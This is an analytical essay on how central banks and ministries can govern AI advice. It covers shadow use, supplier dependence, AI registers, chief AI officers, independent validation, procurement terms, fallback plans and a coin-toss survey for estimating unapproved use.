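A central bank has to decide as an institution which AI systems to buy and what to do when a supplier raises the price. Its economists don't make these decisions, so even well-trained ones can't protect it from every risk of AI advice. The bank should judge the decisions by its mission, the purpose that law or mandate gives it. Accurate forecasts and quick notes are only means to that purpose, so AI could improve both while the bank serves its purpose less well.

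### How AI advice can displace a mission

A target that is easy to measure can replace the mandate. For example, a supervisor responsible for preventing bank failures might use an AI system that flags banks with weak reported figures. If managers judge staff by how few flags remain open, staff will concentrate on closing flags, while banks learn which figures trigger a flag and move their risks elsewhere. Danielsson and Uthemann cite the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. Institutions had this problem long before AI, but AI makes it easier to score many more things, including some that have little to do with the mission.

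Staff can adopt AI tools before their leaders have made any decision about them. The West Midlands police chief told MPs that his force did not use AI, but an unauthorised Copilot search had already introduced an invented football match into the force's evidence.

Advice can also become hard to reject. If a ministry stops making its own forecasts because an AI system has made better ones for years, a minister who doubts the system's next forecast has no other forecast to use.

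A supplier can change the model or its terms. American agencies have relied heavily on trial periods and discounts from AI companies, and these are now ending. Sterling Thomas is chief scientist at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for the US Congress. In November 2026 he predicted that the end of these deals could slow federal use of AI over the next eight to ten months, according to ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*. An agency that has reorganised its work around a cheap tool may then have to cut back for reasons unrelated to public need.

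Finally, values built into a model can bias the options it offers. In a hypothetical case, a model asked how to shorten hospital waiting lists might suggest three ways to use private clinics and leave out training more surgeons. There is little evidence of such bias in real policy advice. Dunn reports that someone who had been involved at the highest level in the British government's use of AI took the worry seriously, but Dunn names no decision that a model's values changed.

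The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has told agencies to collect information from suppliers to assess whether their language models meet "unbiased AI" principles, as Collins (2026) reports in *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*. If suppliers adjust their models to win American contracts, ministries in other countries may get the adjusted models too, even if they don't share those principles.

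### Entry by stealth and the shadow decision-maker

In the lecture slides *When AI becomes a central banker and supervisor* (April 2024), Danielsson predicted that AI would probably enter the authorities "by stealth". He expected it to present advice in a way that is hard to reject, which would make it a "shadow decision-maker".

Danielsson expects AI to earn people's trust on routine tasks and then be given harder ones. In later slides, *AI and financial stability* (2025), he compares this to the Peter principle, under which organisations promote people until they reach a job they can't do. He and Uthemann argue that limiting AI to an advisory role won't last long. Once an institution depends on AI for advice, it may have no alternative to accepting that advice. Danielsson also thinks promises to always keep a human in the loop are usually not credible when AI saves a lot of money.

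Surveys support the claim about stealth. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, July 2026) reported that 27% of government professionals use AI tools their organisation has not approved. In Canada, KPMG (2025) found that only 22% of public sector organisations had adopted AI, but half of the public servants who use it at work rely on publicly available tools. A union survey of 900 New Zealand public servants, reported by the NZ Herald, found that 94% described their use of AI as self-initiated, and only 12% of those who used it had received training.

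These figures don't all measure the same thing. An employer may allow a public tool, and "self-initiated" in the New Zealand survey meant only that no work process required it. Forrester's *Small Purchases, Big Risks* points out that suppliers now build AI into everyday software such as grammar checkers, so some people may also use unapproved AI without realising it.

The surveys provide no evidence for Danielsson's claim about a shadow decision-maker, because the reported questions don't cover whether AI advice reached a minister or whether she could have rejected it. The claim remains a prediction, and it assumes that institutions will give up their other sources of advice. The European Central Bank has used its inflation model since 2022 and still makes a staff projection, so an institution can use AI for years without becoming dependent on it.

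### Seven structures and what they leave open

Institutions can combine several structures, since each works against some threats and not others.

| Structure | What it does | Main threat it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of uses | Lists each system, its purpose and the person responsible | Adoption before leaders decide | Staff's private use of chatbots |
| Chief AI officer | Gives a named person the power to approve or stop a use | Adoption before leaders decide | The officer may also have to promote AI |
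| Cross-department board | Lets departments share problems and agree how to read the rules | Supplier changes that affect several departments | Members may stop meeting |
| Independent validation | Has people with no stake in a system test it | Targets that replace the mandate, tilted options | Much policy advice has no outcome to test against |
| Outside panel | Brings in critics from outside the institution | Tilted options | The institution can ignore them |
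| Procurement terms | Secure notice of changes, records and rights to the data | Supplier changes | A small buyer may have to accept the supplier's terms |
| Plan for working without the system | Keeps the staff, data and practice needed to do the work by other means | Advice that is hard to reject, supplier changes | It costs money even when nothing goes wrong |

### Registers and chief AI officers

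The US government's register of AI uses covers about 40 agencies, excluding the Department of Defense. It had about 3,600 entries for 2025, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. But more than a quarter of the increase came from NASA, which went from 18 entries to 425. NASA had started listing research projects it previously left out, and a spokeswoman said its actual use had not changed much. The register is therefore a poor measure of how fast AI is spreading, though it can still help a legislator find out what a particular agency uses.

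Registers are also likely to miss the use that Danielsson worries about. In the Government Chief Digital Officer's *cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)*, 70 New Zealand agencies reported 272 uses, about four each. An official who starts using a chatbot on her own initiative, as most users in the union survey did, is unlikely to appear in such a count.

Some agencies don't report their AI uses. A 2022 law requires American agencies to publish a list of them every year, but the Small Business Administration, which had used AI since at least 2021, first did so in March 2026, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. An unpublished internal list from 2024 contained 21 uses, and officials told GAO that they had since paused or ended each one or had never put it into service.

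The same agency's chief AI officer is also its chief information officer, a post that changed hands several times early in the second Trump administration. Combining the jobs is convenient, but someone who runs the computer systems may treat the quality of policy advice as a technical matter. Danielsson argues that a central bank's financial stability staff should lead on AI, not the IT department or "some AI hub". These staff understand the bank's purpose, though they would need help from people who can test the systems.

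American chief AI officers can waive safeguards, and an officer who also has to increase the use of AI has a reason to grant waivers.

Britain has put its AI leadership at the centre of government. The Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, launched in July 2026, directs the government's AI strategy and must also increase AI adoption across the public sector. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, leads the taskforce, while Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, chairs it and reports directly to the prime minister. In August, Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that Ollie Ilott, a civil servant, will lead it.

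When a minister and a civil servant both lead a body in different senses, a department with an urgent question may not know which of them to ask. In October the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the UK government, recommended a single lead on AI sovereignty, according to the Cyprus Mail's *UK urged to build domestic tech capabilities or lose AI sovereignty* (2026). The concern behind AI sovereignty is that countries without their own AI will depend on a few mostly American companies.

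Around the start of December, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI that he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. A prime minister can settle disputes between departments but has little time to check whether a particular drafting tool works. Since the Taskforce has to promote AI, another body should judge whether a particular use was a mistake.

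### Boards that stop meeting and panels without power

The Pentagon's Responsible AI Working Council is supposed to bring different parts of the department together to discuss common problems. In an October 2026 report, GAO found that the council stopped meeting in late 2024 and did not resume until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI, according to The Vanguard USA's *GAO*. The council was therefore inactive while the department was writing rules that its members would have to apply.

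Four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that working together could have eased. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that GAO recommended a charter setting out members' duties and how often they meet. A charter would help, but somebody also has to organise the meetings. The division that set up the council had filled only three of its ten posts in February 2026, and officials did not expect to fill the others during a reorganisation.

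Britain's Responsible AI Advisory Panel, which consists of outsiders, first met in March 2026. It advises ministers, the Government Digital Service and individual projects, and has worked with teams developing AI tutors for schools. Its chair, Tennison, writes that the panel is a pilot and "not a governance body", and that it cannot give assurance that public bodies are using AI responsibly.

Early advice can still be useful, because a team can change a design more easily than a finished system. But Tennison describes nothing that obliges a team to follow the advice. The panel's position is also fragile. It was set up to advise ministers at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the government ended as a standalone department in July, according to Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* (2026). One easy way to strengthen such a panel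 would be to require project teams to publish a reply whenever they reject its advice.

### Validation by people who don't need the system

Commercial banks commonly assign separate staff to test their risk models, because a trading desk that profits from a low estimate is a poor judge of whether it is too low. A separate validation team would give a ministry the same kind of independence.

The comparison with banks is only partial, because a bank can compare a model's predicted losses with actual ones, while a ministry seldom learns how a rejected option would have turned out. Araujo, Bruno and colleagues note in *Generative artificial intelligence in central banking* that methods for systematically assessing the output of generative AI remain limited.

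A validator can still check whether the system's options favor one political side. She could ask it for options on 50 past decisions and compare its answers with lists written by specialists with different political views. If the system left out regulation in 30 cases where the specialists had included it, but left out tax cuts in only five, she would have found a bias, though not its cause. The specialists' lists may also be biased, so she should keep each specialist's list as well as any combined one.

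The supplier should not see the test questions, because it could adjust the model to do well on them. OMB's guidance tells agencies to base independent evaluations on data the supplier can't see, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*.

Institutions can also claim to have safeguards before testing is complete. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that a NASA spokesperson said the agency's one high-impact use of AI had proper guardrails, but NASA's own register recorded that nobody had completed an independent review.

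### Contracts and a plan for working without the system

A public body has most influence over how an AI system will work before it signs the contract, because it can still choose another supplier. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) proposes requirements to include in tenders. Staff should be able to override or suspend the system's recommendations. The system should log inputs, outputs and model versions, which helps with traceability. The buyer should be able to approve model updates and get guarantees of stable behaviour for critical functions. Before accepting the system, the buyer should test these features with representative users.

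The right to approve updates would be especially valuable to a central bank, which could then repeat its validation before economists start using a new version. But Abbasi and colleagues based their proposal on existing literature and have not tested it in real purchases. A large company may also refuse to maintain an old model for one ministry.

Missing contract terms can get in the way of an agency's mission. Biometric Update reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which coordinates disaster relief, could not share some results of a mapping model with federal and state partners because it had not secured the necessary data rights when it awarded the contract.

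Agencies are not systematically learning from such mistakes. FedScoop's *Agencies fall short on documenting AI acquisition best practices, GAO says* reports that GAO examined 44 AI contracts and agreements. Officials at all four agencies it covered said that their policies did not require them to collect lessons learned, and that they had been left to work out for themselves how to buy AI.

GAO also found that buying AI as a service is often better, because the supplier's service affects results more than the algorithm does. This may improve performance, but it can also make the agency more dependent on the supplier. *GAO Identifies Key Challenges in Federal AI Procurement in New Report* (Collins, 2026) describes some purchases in which companies offer AI before the agency has defined a need for it. The agency then has to find a purpose for the tool, when it should have started with its mission.

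Contracts also determine who pays for errors. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. A ministry could therefore have to pay for a fault it could not have prevented.

Institutions can depend less on suppliers by running open models on their own computers. Araujo and colleagues suggest small language models for specialised tasks, and Danielsson recommends that authorities run open-source ones. But he expects authorities to outsource much of their AI because the private sector's systems are hard to match in-house.

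An institution that can't replace its AI supplier quickly needs to be able to work without the system for a while. Danielsson warns that AI systems in finance can't simply be switched off, because other systems depend on them and a shutdown might cause more disruption. Ministries could face a milder version of this problem. If analysts each write four notes a week with AI and two without it, a ministry with ten analysts can still produce 20 notes a week during an outage. If it has cut three of those posts, it can produce only 14.

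A useful plan states which work must continue, who will do it and where they will find the data. Staff also need to practise, for example by producing one forecast a year with the system switched off. Institutions need to prepare for cyberattacks as well as problems with suppliers. When the Department for Work and Pensions suffered a cyberattack in 2026, Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools.

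### Whether these bodies change decisions

GAO's findings mostly concern whether an oversight body exists, meets and has enough staff, which is easier to establish than whether it changed a decision. For example, GAO found that the Pentagon had not completed 29 of the 64 efforts in its responsible AI plan by April 2026. This shows that implementation was slow, but not whether the completed efforts had any effect.

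US federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply minimum safeguards to high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Department of Veterans Affairs had retired four high-impact uses or returned them to pre-deployment. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any use that did not meet the standards. Other agencies missed the deadline or reclassified some uses, and the reclassifications could be corrections or ways to avoid the rules. The General Services Administration said it had not had to end any use, but its register doesn't classify uses by risk.

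These are largely the agencies' own accounts, and the agencies may have planned to retire some of the systems anyway. Still, the deadline appears to have stopped some uses, probably because agencies faced a fixed date and a consequence for missing it. The Pentagon's council had no fixed schedule, and the British panel cannot stop anything. None of these cases shows a governance body changing policy advice.

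### Central or departmental control

Central banks govern their use of AI in different ways. Araujo and colleagues describe bank-wide steering committees, hubs that work with AI teams in each area, and arrangements in which each business area governs its own use. Most central banks in their early 2026 survey, whose results are preliminary, had a structure of this kind, but the survey doesn't show which works best.

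A central body can negotiate with suppliers for all departments and warn them when one finds a fault. It can also interpret the rules consistently; GAO found that inconsistent interpretation was a problem in the Pentagon. But if it buys one model for the whole government, it spreads that model's errors and values across the government. It also knows less about each department's mission than the department does. A unit in the prime minister's office can test whether an assistant invents citations, but it is poorly placed to judge whether a note on fish stocks omits an option that the law requires ministers to consider.

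Departments have that knowledge, but their leaders may want results quickly. Britain's defence AI taskforce, launched in June 2026, has exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls so that it can move fast, according to the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*. Urgent military needs may justify these exemptions, but similar ones in a ministry could remove the checks that protect its mission.

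It seems best for the centre to run the register, negotiate contract terms and test common tools, while each department decides what to use the tools for and keeps its own plan for working without them. An independent body such as a central bank can share test results with the government, but it should choose its own forecasting tools to protect its independence. Under Ben Green's proposal for institutional oversight, it would also have to justify that choice publicly.

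### Whether strict rules drive AI use out of sight

A common objection to strict rules is that staff will use AI anyway and stop telling anyone. Danielsson writes that unauthorised use is impossible to prevent entirely and requires "governance frameworks, not just bans". Apolitical, a learning platform for public servants, notes that many employees hesitate to disclose that they use AI.

Some evidence comes from the Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026, a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries. Kiteworks' *U.K. Government AI Adoption* reports that where staff had poor access to AI tools and support, 64% of enthusiastic users logged in to personal accounts at work. Kiteworks sells data-security software, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. Poor access also doesn't imply strict rules, since an office may have neither tools nor rules. In the New Zealand survey,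 58% said nobody had told them what information not to upload to public AI platforms, which suggests a lack of rules more than an excess of them.

The objection therefore counts more against bans that offer no alternative than against strict rules in general. Kiteworks' *Shadow AI Crisis* reports that public servants in the index said they needed clear guidance (38%) and easier tools (36%) far more often than a dedicated budget (12%). An institution could provide a good approved tool, keep a firm ban on entering confidential data into other tools, and promise not to punish anyone for disclosing that AI helped with a draft. The promise matters because a senior official needs to know that AI was used even if the analyst broke a rule by using it.

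The institution can also estimate hidden use without identifying anyone. Each employee privately tosses a coin. If it lands on heads, she answers "yes" whatever the truth is. If it lands on tails, she says truthfully whether she has used an unapproved AI tool for work in the past month. Nobody can tell what an individual "yes" means. If a share p of staff has used such a tool, the expected share of "yes" answers is

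y = 1/2 + p/2, so p = 2y − 1.

If 640 out of 1,000 employees answer "yes", the estimated rate of unapproved use is 2 × 0.64 − 1 = 28%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. The method works only if people trust it and follow the instructions. Repeating the survey six months after a new rule would show whether unapproved use had fallen or people had merely stopped mentioning it.
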